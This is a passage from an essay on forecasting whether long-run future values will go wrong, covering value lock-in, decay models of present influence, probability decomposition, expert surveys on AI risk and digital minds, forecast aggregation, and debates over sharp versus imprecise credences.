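Sceptics can point out that people have often tried to make their values permanent and have nearly always failed. MacAskill lists several ideological purges to show that powerful people would probably use the tools of lock-in if they had them, but his examples also support the sceptics. Mary I burned Protestants to make England Catholic, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years. Stalin's successor denounced him within three years of his death. Pol Pot lost power in early 1979, months after reportedly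 urging his followers to purify the party.

The Albigensian Crusade is harder for the sceptic to explain away. Between 1209 and 1229, the Pope's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared across Europe. But the Church lost parts of southern France to Protestantism in the sixteenth century, so it may be easier to destroy a moral tradition permanently than to make another one last.

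Some values have survived much longer than these regimes. MacAskill points to the liberal ideals in the American Constitution, which have lasted about 250 years in a modified form. Hatred of Jews in some German towns may have persisted for nearly six centuries. But these periods are short compared with the far future. For a set of values to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its chance of collapse must be only about 0.7% per century. Lasting 250 years doesn't establish a rate that low, since values with a 25% chance of collapse per century would survive that long about half the time.

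Other critics question MacAskill's description of the process. In *What We Owe the Future*, he compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind this comparison: that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity. Holden Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously and has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in most important century: lock-in* that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

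MacAskill has a good reply to the argument from past failures. Every earlier attempt at lock-in depended on mortal rulers and unreliable successors, and if technology removes those weaknesses, the old failure rate no longer applies. But this reply relies on predictions about machines that nobody has built instead of a long historical record. Past rulers also failed for reasons they didn't foresee, and the designers of a permanent constitution could have the same problem. It would be reasonable to expect the next attempt to last longer than earlier ones, without being confident that it would last 10,000 years.

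### How the present loses its influence

Tarsney's model in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* covers everything between rapid change and permanent lock-in. Suppose a campaign today raises the chance that digital minds have legal protection a thousand years from now, when his far future begins. From then on, the campaign makes a difference only until some event settles the matter regardless of what the campaign achieved. For example, a coup might abolish the protection, or a later movement might win it if the first campaign had failed.

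Tarsney calls these *exogenous nullifying events*. If they happen at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). This is also the share of the campaign's influence that remains.

The two-state model works in the same way. Suppose each century has a 10% chance of an upheaval that resets values, regardless of what they were before, and leaves them wrong 70% of the time. Sound values then have a 7% chance per century of going wrong (0.1 × 0.7), and wrong values have a 3% chance of coming right (0.1 × 0.3). These are the rates in the two-state model, and they correspond to an *r* of about 0.001 a year.

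If the campaign raises the chance of success by *p*, and success is worth *v* a year, the campaign's expected value over a very long future is

*pv* ∫₀^∞ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *pv*/*r*

Cutting *r* by a factor of ten therefore makes the campaign ten times as valuable. The effect can be far greater if civilisation spreads through space. The number of stars within a given distance grows roughly with the cube of that distance, so *v* grows with the cube of time, and the same cut in *r* can multiply the expected value by as much as 10,000. But exponential decay eventually overtakes cubic growth. In Tarsney's calculations for *r* = 0.001, the expected benefit per year peaks after about 3,000 years, and 99% of the total arrives within about 10,000 years.

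He uses the model to compare spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. He deliberately makes assumptions that count against preventing extinction. For example, he assumes the money lowers the risk of extinction by only two in 100 trillion. Preventing extinction then does more good only if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves the solar system, *r* has to be below about one in 80 million.

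Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for changes in values and institutions than for survival, because people can more easily undo such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. This is a serious objection to working on values, but it would be much weaker if a lock-in were close. MacAskill argues that even extinction might not leave our part of the universe permanently without a civilisation. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build one. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle here. On his guesses, the chance that one or the other would replace us is about 75%.

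Nobody knows what *r* is, and this uncertainty makes the present matter more than it would at the average rate. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.00001. At the average of the two rates, only about 0.6% of today's influence would remain after 10,000 years. At the lower rate about 90% would remain, and at the higher rate almost none, so the expected share is about 45%. Tarsney explains that the longer a state of affairs lasts, the more likely it is that the rate was low, so over very long periods the lowest plausible rate matters most.

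The same reasoning can let very small probabilities dominate the decision. If Tarsney assigns a probability of one in a thousand to humanity settling space, and the same probability to *r* being at most one in a million if humanity does settle space, preventing extinction becomes about 47 times as valuable as the public health spending. He is uneasy about letting such unlikely possibilities decide what people should do.

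Less extreme uncertainty about *r* can also affect a forecaster's probability of misalignment. If she gives the two rates above equal probability, and still assumes that upheavals leave values wrong 70% of the time, the chance of wrong values in 10,000 years is about 84% given that today's values are wrong and 38% given that they are sound.

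## Building a probability and checking it

The usual way to build a probability from smaller judgments is to divide the future into cases, estimate the chance of wrong values in each, and weight each estimate by how likely the case is. Suppose a forecaster gives an 84% chance of wrong values in 10,000 years if today's values are wrong, and a 38% chance if they are sound. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that today's values are wrong, her total is 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.38, or about 70%. The 70% essay doesn't use this method, but it contains enough figures for us to try it.

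She first needs a precise claim. Suppose she uses the earlier one, that if humans keep control of their future, the values guiding it in 10,000 years will lose at least half of the best feasible value. Values count as sound here if they lose less than half.

She also needs a starting probability, and can use the 73% from the record of past moral error, which assumes an even chance that the old causes persist. That was the chance of a grave wrong, not of losing half the best feasible value, so someone with a fussy moral view should start higher and someone with an easygoing view lower. The number is still useful as a check. If her detailed calculation ends at 10%, she should either be able to explain why the future will be so much better than the past or look for a mistake.

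### The essay's component figures

The 70% essay contains these guesses.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People follow the moral advice of AIs and optimise for value | about 1 in 5 |
| Nobody ever works out which beings are conscious | about 20% |
| People terraform a few planets, if humanity survives | about 50% |
| People neglect the interests of digital minds | below 50% |
| People trying to maximise value don't dominate the future | above 50% |
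| Far-future values are at least slightly misaligned | maybe 70% |

The terraforming figure matters least. People mostly want to preserve nature where it already exists, and space agencies take great care not to carry microbes to other planets. About two-thirds of 75 high school students in one survey did support terraforming Mars, but that is weak evidence about other people's views. The essay's author expects people to terraform a few planets at most, perhaps to live on them, and thinks the effect would be tiny compared with the welfare of digital minds. So a 50% chance of terraforming doesn't imply a 50% chance of losing much value.

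The most promising route to sound values, in his view, is that AIs work out what is best and people do it. Suppose this has a 20% chance of happening and always leads to sound values. Let *q* be the chance that values turn out sound when people *don't* follow the advice. A 70% chance of misalignment leaves a 30% chance of sound values, so

0.30 = 0.20 + 0.80*q*

and *q* is 0.125. All the other routes together have a 12.5% chance of working when this one fails.

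That number doesn't appear in the essay, but it fits the text fairly well. The essay describes listening to AIs as probably the most likely way to get a near-optimal future. With *q* at 12.5%, this route contributes 20 percentage points to the chance of such a future, and all the others together contribute 10. The essay also calls it "pretty unlikely" that the moral circle will come to include all conscious beings without AI advice, and adds that people with a complete moral circle might still see no reason to create happy lives. But "pretty unlikely" could just as easily mean 5% or 20%, which would make the chance of misalignment 76% or 64%, respectively.

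The other figures don't narrow this down much. If a future that nobody is trying to optimise always counts as misaligned, the chance of misalignment is above 50%. If following the AIs' advice always leads to sound values, the chance is at most 80%. So 70% is consistent with the rest of the essay, but so are 55% and 78%.

If there is a 40% chance that people neglect digital minds, the other 30 percentage points of the 70% chance of misalignment must come from futures in which people treat digital minds well but get something else badly wrong. That is half of the remaining 60%. The likely mistake in these futures is leaving most of the universe empty, which the author considers the most likely serious error. A reader who sees nothing wrong with empty galaxies could accept all his predictions about what people will do and still put the chance of misalignment not far above 40%.

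The assumption that good advice leads to sound values is also too generous. People might follow AIs that have worked out ethics but not which minds can suffer. If the 20% chance of permanent ignorance is independent of whether people follow the advice, people both follow good advice and have an answer about consciousness in only 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of futures. To keep the total at 70%, *q* would have to rise to 17.5%. But AIs that can settle ethics may well be able to settle consciousness too, which would bring the 16% closer to 20%. Cautious people might also protect digital minds without knowing whether they are conscious.

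### Filling in the other routes

We can check whether 12.5% is reasonable by building it from parts. Suppose that, without AI advice, the moral circle has a 25% chance of growing to include every conscious being. If it does, suppose there is a 30% chance that people will also want to fill space with good lives. The chance of both is 7.5%. Suppose also that a minority with the right values has a separate 5% chance of getting most of what it wants through trade. The chance that at least one of these routes works is then 1 − 0.925 × 0.95, or about 12%.

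These numbers are invented, and other people would choose quite different ones. Someone who gives 50% to each of the first two steps and 20% to trade gets 40%. The table shows how the chance of misalignment depends on the two main inputs.

| Chance that people follow good AI advice | Other routes work 5% of the time | Other routes work 12.5% of the time | Other routes work 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
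| 10% | 86% | 79% | 54% |
| 20% | 76% | 70% | 48% |
| 40% | 57% | 53% | 36% |

Near the middle of the table, raising either input by one percentage point lowers the chance of misalignment by a little over 0.8 points, so it makes sense to work hardest on the input she is least sure of, which is probably the second. The essay discusses AI advice at length, but the other routes include everything else that might happen in 10,000 years.

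Small differences within the table don't mean much, because a forecaster who can't defend 12.5% over 10% can't defend 70% over 72% either. The table is more useful for showing which changes would take her from "probably misaligned" to "probably sound". She would have to be much more optimistic about the other routes, or about both inputs at once.

### Errors that occur together

She could also build her estimate from the possible errors instead of the routes to success. The 70% essay lists eight ways for values to go wrong, including spreading wild nature, neglecting digital minds, mistaking conscious beings for unconscious ones, and failing to create happy lives. It gives no separate probability for most of them. If each had a 14% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.86⁸, or about 70%. If they always occurred together, it would be 14%.

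The truth is presumably in between. Some items overlap by definition, since a society that neglects all digital minds also neglects the strange and uncharismatic ones, which the essay lists separately. Others share a cause, because a society that never thinks hard about ethics is more likely to make all eight mistakes.

Suppose the future civilisation is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful one has a 4% chance of making each error and a careless one has a 24% chance, so the average is still 14%. The chance of at least one error is 28% for the careful civilisation and 89% for the careless one. The overall chance is 58%, compared with 70% when the errors are independent. If the careful civilisation never errs and the careless one has a 28% chance of making each error, the overall chance falls to 46%.

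The average number of errors is 8 × 0.14 = 1.12 in every version. When errors occur together, fewer futures contain any, but those with errors have more of them. A lower probability of misalignment therefore doesn't guarantee a better future on average.

Errors can also exclude each other. A civilisation that leaves other planets empty can't also cover them with suffering wildlife. If eight errors each had an 8.75% chance and no two could occur together, the chance that one of them occurs would be 8 × 8.75%, or 70%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 52%. A forecaster adding an error to her list should therefore ask how likely it is in the futures where none of the others has happened.

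The same problem affects the choice between ensuring survival and improving values. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, and expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value. With exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating the risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. But he points out that a world on the edge of catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly led. If the worlds we saved achieved only 5%, saving them would add 1%.

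### Multiplying too many steps

Long chains of steps create a different problem. Suppose someone takes the four steps discussed earlier, from AIs finding the right moral view to powerful people acting on it, and adds a fifth, that nobody stops them. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which makes misalignment 67% likely.

Now suppose she instead lists what must happen for values to go wrong: AIs must fail to correct them, the moral circle must stop growing, bargaining must fail, later generations must fail to correct the errors, and abundance must fail to make the errors harmless. If she thinks each of these is 80% likely, given the earlier ones, misalignment is 33% likely. This is the opposite of her first conclusion, although she used the same kind of reasonable-sounding number both times.

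At least one set of numbers must be wrong. People tend to choose 80% for a step they think will probably happen, because 95% sounds overconfident. This caution does little harm to a single estimate, but the error grows with every multiplication. Eight steps at 95% each have a 66% chance of all happening, compared with 17% at 80% each.

The other common mistake is forgetting that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. If powerful people have already asked AIs for moral advice and believed it, they are unusually interested in doing what is right, so the chance that they act on the advice should be higher than for powerful people in general.

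A chain can also leave out the alternatives, such as a second attempt a century later or a different route to the same view.

One test is to split a step in two. Suppose a forecaster gives "people believe the advice" 80%, then splits it into "people understand the advice" and "people who understand it believe it". The two new probabilities should multiply to 80%, as they would if each were about 89%. If she gives each 80%, she gets 64%, and the drop comes only from how she divided the question. Another test is to estimate the probability of misalignment directly as well as the probability of sound values, as we just did. If the two don't add up to 100%, she should revise them until they do.

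### What other published numbers measure

Other people have published probabilities that look comparable to 70%, but most of them answer different questions.

MacAskill's 5–10%, which Forethought reported, is the average share of achievable value he expects if humanity survives. If no future is worse than extinction and the average is at most 10%, then at most 20% of futures can be worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, because 20% of futures at half value would already produce a 10% average. If bad values were the only reason the other futures fell short, his chance of misalignment would be at least 80% on our forecaster's definition.

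That conclusion fails if some futures are worse than extinction. If 30% of futures were perfect and the other 70% were worth −0.29, the average would again be about 10%. So 5–10% could be consistent with a 70% chance of misalignment only if the misaligned futures were bad enough to cancel out most of the value of the good ones. The 70% essay doesn't predict this, since it holds that slightly misaligned values would probably still produce a good world overall.

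In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people who work on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median answers were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them. For the questions in the table, participants had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to describe the world ten years later.

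| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% |
| Share who think they should have basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share who think they should also have civil rights | 30% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds persistently say they deserve legal protection | 80% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 persistently say they deserve civil rights | 70% |

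These answers support the worry about neglect. Participants also expected companies to produce most digital minds, and the public to greatly underestimate how much those minds can gain or suffer in total. Some participants noted that public support may not be enough, because people who condemn factory farms often keep buying from them.

Yet participants leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds' welfare to be positive overall, and only 20% of those who answered expected it to be negative. That 20% is a share of people, but it is easy to mistake for a probability. Suppose four of five experts each see a 40% chance that welfare will be negative, and the fifth sees a 60% chance. Only one in five expects negative welfare, but the average probability they give it is 44%.

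Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The survey also covers the first ten years, when laws and habits will be new. We can reasonably use it to forecast how people will treat digital minds at first, but not whether they would still be neglecting them after thousands of years.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers measure something less directly related to values. AI Impacts, a research project, has run them since 2016 and describes its latest in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), their median probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5%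 a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied.

Our forecaster's claim excludes extinction and loss of control, so the survey can't be used to test it. The survey would matter if she counted those outcomes as misalignment too. With a 10% chance of them and a 70% chance of misalignment otherwise, her total would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70, or 73%. With the survey's mean in place of 10%, it would be about 75%. Because the total is already so high, even a large disagreement about AI takeover would change it little.

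An earlier AI Impacts survey, described in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), asked a broader question. Researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as extinction. Even the best category is compatible with misaligned values, because a society could flourish by today's standards and still lose most of the value of the best feasible future, as a common-sense utopia would on fussy moral views.

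The medians from such questions also need care, because they may not add up to 100%. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers for the five outcomes were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 80%. This can happen even when each person's answers add up to 100%. If three people are each certain of a different outcome, each outcome gets the answers 100%, 0% and 0%, so every median is zero. Someone who needs a coherent set of probabilities can use the means, which do add up to 100%, or rescale the medians.

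Wording also makes a large difference. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the even-odds date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap. People who answer such similar questions so differently might also give very different probabilities for "slightly misaligned values" and "values that lose half of what is possible" without thinking about how the two are related.

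People sometimes report a forecast of what others will believe as if it were the probability that the belief is true. The Forecasting Research Institute made this error with a result from *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of AI experts, and later corrected it. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the institute reported this as a plain probability. But an expert could be sure that exactly 23% would say this, and also sure that they would be wrong. Similarly, a forecast that most people in the far future will approve of their society's values doesn't tell us how likely those values are to be sound.

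### Combining forecasts

Suppose three forecasters agree on what the claim means and give it probabilities of 40%, 70% and 97%. The simple average is 69%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the forecasters' odds are 0.67, 2.33 and 32.3. Multiplying these together and taking the cube root gives odds of about 3.7, which is a probability of about 79%.

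The second method gives more influence to the forecaster at 97%, because going from 97% to 99% roughly triples the odds, whereas going from 50% to 52% hardly changes them. This extra influence makes sense if people who give extreme probabilities have good reasons for them, but not if they are overconfident. One person who says 100% would force the combined figure to 100%, whatever everyone else thought.

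One clear advantage of averaging odds is that if all three forecasters learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds also double. They therefore get the same result whether they combine their forecasts before or after learning it. With a simple average of probabilities, the order usually matters.

Neither method accounts for whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence, which affects how confident their agreement should make us. Suppose two people start at 50% and each moves to 70% after finding some evidence. If they found the same evidence, the answer is still 70%. If they found independent evidence of equal strength, we should multiply the odds, which gives (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 5.4, or a probability of about 84%.

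*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case of agreement without independence. The study asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about extinction and disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the surveyed researchers gave. But the models had probably learned from published surveys of those researchers, and their developers' training choices also affected the answers, so the 241 answers add very little to the evidence that went into the surveys. Essays about far-future values have the same problem on a smaller scale, since many of their writers have read the same books and each other's posts.

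Averaging makes no sense when people are estimating different things. A total utilitarian who puts the probability of misalignment at 95% and an easygoing liberal who puts it at 20% may differ only in how they judge the same future. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 69%, but that isn't the probability of misalignment as either of them defines it. They would do better to agree on what will probably happen and then debate how good it would be.

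Discussion may not bring people's estimates closer together, even when they are answering the same question. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The participants were specialists in those threats and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups had four months to discuss their reasons, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much.

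If both sides had weighed the evidence impartially, four months of argument should have brought them closer. Karger and colleagues think it more likely that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, which fits this explanation. That pattern would also fit a sincere belief that the danger will come later, so it doesn't show on its own that they were biased.

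Forecasters run no risk of embarrassment over far-future values, so we should expect disagreements to last at least as long, and we shouldn't take someone's refusal to change their mind as a sign that they know something. An outsider who can't tell which side is right might reasonably choose a probability between the two sides' estimates, but should remember that this number reflects a disagreement and that neither side believes it.

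### Events that would shift the estimate

Nobody will be able to score the 70% forecast in time to learn from it, but forecasters can say now which earlier events would change their minds. Good candidates are events they consider much more likely if far-future values will be sound than if they will be misaligned.

One obvious test is how people treat digital minds. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a 65% chance that someone will create digital minds by 2100, so this test may come fairly soon. Laws that people enforce would be better evidence than opinion polls, because the history of farm animals shows that people can express sympathy without acting on it. It would also be a bad sign if companies trained digital minds to deny having experiences so that nobody would ask for such laws.

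Factory farming could test the argument that abundance makes bad values harmless. Meat grown without animals may become cheaper than ordinary meat and just as good. The argument will look stronger if people then close the farms, and much weaker if many people pay extra to keep them open.

We may be able to test AI advice even sooner. If a government gave up something valuable because an AI had convinced it that its policy was wrong, that would be evidence that powerful people can follow unwelcome advice. It would also be encouraging if AIs with very different training reached the same moral conclusions, but we would need to know that they hadn't learned them from the same texts.

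MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future is. He thinks viatopia would plausibly have very little existential risk, many flourishing moral outlooks, many futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions. A forecaster could check progress on each within decades. A move away from these conditions, such as one group gaining permanent control of the military, should raise her estimate of the chance of misalignment unless she has good reason to trust that group.

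To see how much such an event should change her estimate, suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that society's values are sound when the first digital minds arrive. She thinks strong legal protection within ten years has a 60% chance if those values are sound and a 20% chance if they are wrong. The overall chance of protection is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. The chance that society's values are sound rises to 0.18/0.32, or 56%, if protection comes in that time, and falls to 18% if it doesn't.

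This changes her estimate for the far future only to the extent that early values affect later ones. The table shows the chance that values are wrong in 10,000 years under the two-state model, in which values that don't freeze end up wrong 70% of the time.

| Chance that values freeze soon after the test | If strong protection arrives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 25% | 63% | 73% |
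| 100% | 44% | 82% |

A new law should change a forecast a lot if the forecaster expects an early lock-in of values, but hardly at all if they expect values to keep changing, however good the law is for the digital minds alive at the time. So two people who disagree about how much a new law matters for the far future may be disagreeing about lock-in.

In every row, the two results average to 70% when weighted by the 32% and 68% chances she gave beforehand. If a person's beliefs are consistent, their current estimate always equals the weighted average of their possible later estimates. So if she expects the news of the next few decades to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now.

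## Whether a single number is justified

A forecaster can compare her current estimate with the average of her possible later ones only if she has a single estimate. Philosophers disagree about whether she should have one when the evidence is as thin as it is for far-future values. Some think a rational person has an exact credence in every claim she considers. Others think she should give a range when the evidence is thin or conflicting, so "between 40% and 95%" could be a better answer than "70%". Still others think we are clueless about the very long-run effects of our actions, so neither a number nor a range will help us work out how to improve them.

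### The case for an exact number

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person would have exact credences, even where any exact figure seems arbitrary. In his opening example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is natural to give a range, such as 10–80%, for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga rejects such ranges because he thinks nobody can explain how a perfectly rational person should act on them.

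His argument uses two bets on the same claim, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You care only about money, and you know that someone will offer you A and then immediately B. You learn nothing about the weather in between. If you accept both bets, you gain $5 whether or not it rains.

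If your credence in rain is exactly *p*, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars to you, which is positive when *p* is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 40%. Every *p* meets at least one of these conditions, so anyone with an exact credence will accept at least one bet. But if your credence is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive value at some numbers in the range and a negative value at others. If that makes each bet optional, you may refuse A and then B, and so miss the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

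A foundation could make the same mistake with far-future values. Suppose it puts the probability of misalignment between 40% and 95%. One project gains 10 units if values are misaligned and loses 20 if they are sound, so it is worthwhile if that probability is above 67%. Another loses 5 if they are misaligned and gains 25 if they are sound, so it is worthwhile if the probability is below 83%. The foundation could reject both, although together they guarantee a gain of 5 units.

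Elga considers several ways to defend ranges. You could evaluate every bet at the midpoint of your range, which is 45% for the toothpaste. But then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste at exactly $45, which is as suspiciously precise as a credence of exactly 45%. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow your range for rain to 60–80%, so that you would then accept Bet B. But by the same logic, putting on a poncho should make you more confident that it will rain, even though your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

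A third proposal is that refusing both bets is irrational even though each refusal is fine by itself. Elga replies that once Bet B arrives, its consequences are the same whether or not you were offered Bet A. If you care only about consequences, the earlier offer shouldn't affect what you may do now.

This reply is less convincing than the others. You knew about both bets beforehand, so you could have chosen a plan for the pair. Accepting both leaves you $5 better off than refusing both, whatever the weather, so accepting both is better on every probability in your range. Elga could still ask why you should stick to the plan once Bet B arrives. That may be a deep problem for a theory of perfect rationality, but a foundation can mostly avoid it by choosing its projects as a set.

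Other philosophers have defended ranges. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) holds that Elga's argument fails if a range is a kind of vagueness, like the lack of an exact height at which a person becomes tall. Isaac Levi accepted that his theory allows people to refuse both bets.

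Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value across one's range is highest. Someone who follows it and thinks ahead will see that if she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, which is worth −$7.50 at the bottom of her range. If she accepts A, she will then accept B to secure the $5. So she accepts both. But the rule is extremely cautious, since it makes her judge every option by the probability in her range that is worst for it.

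Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't support 70% in particular. He points out that his view allows people with the same evidence to have different exact credences. One forecaster could say 55% and another 90%, and both could meet his standard.

### Ranges for thin evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that for some questions, such as the social position of wealthy people decades ahead, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability". The philosopher James Joyce proposes representing such uncertainty with a set of probability functions. Each function is a complete, consistent set of credences that the evidence doesn't rule out. One function might assign misalignment a probability of 40%, another 70% and another 95%.

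Joyce thinks that even someone with unlimited intelligence should have a range of credences when the evidence doesn't favour one number, so his point is not just that people find it hard to work out their exact credences. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply to Elga, adds that exact credences handle agnosticism badly. For example, someone who has no idea whether far-future values will be misaligned might say 50%, but that commits her to thinking misalignment is exactly as likely as not.

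According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to update a set of probability functions on new evidence is to update each function separately. Suppose a forecaster's probability of misalignment ranges from 40% to 95%, and a country passes a law protecting digital minds that was twice as likely to pass if far-future values will be sound than if they will be misaligned. The odds of misalignment halve, so 40% falls to 25% but 95% falls only to about 90%, which widens her range. If her range had included every number between 0 and 100%, this evidence wouldn't have narrowed it, because as each number moved down, a higher one would have taken its place.

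So it matters whether thin evidence should produce a range that wide. The philosopher Roger White formulated a principle that your range should include every objective chance your evidence leaves open. For far-future values, that could be almost every probability from 0 to 1. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, recounts Joyce's counterexample, a coin with a grey side and a black side. You know only that someone drew it at random from an urn where every coin biased towards grey had a partner equally biased towards black. The coin could have any bias, but your credence that it will land grey should be exactly 50%.

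Joyce's example shows that ranges needn't be so wide, but he offers no rule for deciding how wide they should be. A forecaster who can't say why her range is 40–95% rather than 50–90% has replaced one arbitrary number with two, though people can at least tell from the range that her evidence is weak.

### No neutral starting point

The urn gives an exact answer because the coins come in matched pairs. The principle of indifference extends this reasoning to ignorance in general by assigning equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no more reason to believe one than another. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, illustrates the problem with this principle using a shelf of books with single-colour covers. If you know nothing else, the next book is either red or not red, which suggests a probability of 1/2 for red. But red is also one of *n* possible colours, which suggests 1/*n*.

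The same thing happens with far-future values. The chance of misalignment is 50% if we treat "aligned" and "misaligned" as equally likely, but 87.5% if we treat eight value systems as equally likely to prevail and only one is right. More careful counting won't help because, as with the choice of reference class, we don't know enough to choose between these ways of dividing the possibilities.

Even if the value of the future can be measured, treating all outcomes as equally likely doesn't give a single probability. Suppose that value is proportional to the volume of space that a civilisation fills with good lives. If every share of the reachable volume is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the civilisation will fill less than half of it. If every distance up to the limit is equally likely instead, the chance is 79%, because volume grows with the cube of distance and a civilisation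 must go 79% of the way to the limit to fill half of the volume.

Greaves still thinks some restricted version of the principle is true, though nobody yet knows how to state it. If you know only that a coin has two sides, 50% does seem to be the right credence in heads, and doctors interpret medical trials using similar assumptions. But unlike the sides of a coin, some value systems attract more people or spread more easily than others, and people have arguments for and against each. So neither 50% nor 87.5% is a neutral starting point for a forecaster.

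### A decision with a range

Suppose a programme costs 10 units. It prevents a loss of 20 units if far-future values would otherwise be misaligned, and achieves nothing if they would be sound anyway. If the probability of misalignment is *p*, the programme's net expected value is 20*p* − 10, which is positive only if *p* is above 50%. A funder who puts *p* at 70% should pay for the programme, because its net expected value is 4 units. For a funder whose range for *p* is 40–95%, the net expected value is between −2 and +9 units.

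The usual rule for ranges is *maximality*. As *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* explains it, you prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability distribution in your set, and you may choose any option unless you prefer another to it. This funder may therefore pay for the programme or refuse. Cutting the cost from 10 to 9 wouldn't change that, because the programme's value would still range from −1 to +10. If the funder thought the two options equally good, even a small discount would make paying the better choice.

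| The programme is worth its cost above | Credence of 70% | Range of 40–95% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Fund | Fund |
| 50% | Fund | No verdict |
| 80% | Don't fund | No verdict |
| 97% | Don't fund | Don't fund |

Even when the range doesn't settle whether to fund the programme, more research may be the better choice at every probability in it. Suppose a study could reveal for certain how values would turn out, and the funder would then pay for the programme only if they would be misaligned. If the probability of misalignment is 95%, waiting for the study is worth 9.5 units before its cost, compared with 9 for funding the programme immediately. At 40%, waiting is worth 4 units, compared with nothing for refusing. A study that costs less than 0.5 units is therefore worthwhile at every probability in her range. A real study would be less conclusive, and so worth less. But Greaves and MacAskill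 (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue similarly for paying for research, or saving money, when nobody knows of a good way to help the far future directly.

### Cluelessness

The funder in that example knew what the programme would do, but usually she won't. Greaves asks us to imagine helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when other people meet and conceive children, and so which people are born. One of them might become a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but not helping her could have the same effect in the same way. For every story about one choice there is an equally plausible story about the other, so these unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and considers it harmless.

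Greaves is more worried about *complex cluelessness*, where you have some reasons to think that one action would have better long-run effects than another, different reasons to think that it would have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. A law protecting digital minds is a possible example. It might make kindness customary before values lock in, but it might also entrench a mistaken theory of consciousness or encourage companies to train digital minds to hide their suffering. These possibilities aren't symmetric, so we can't assume that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

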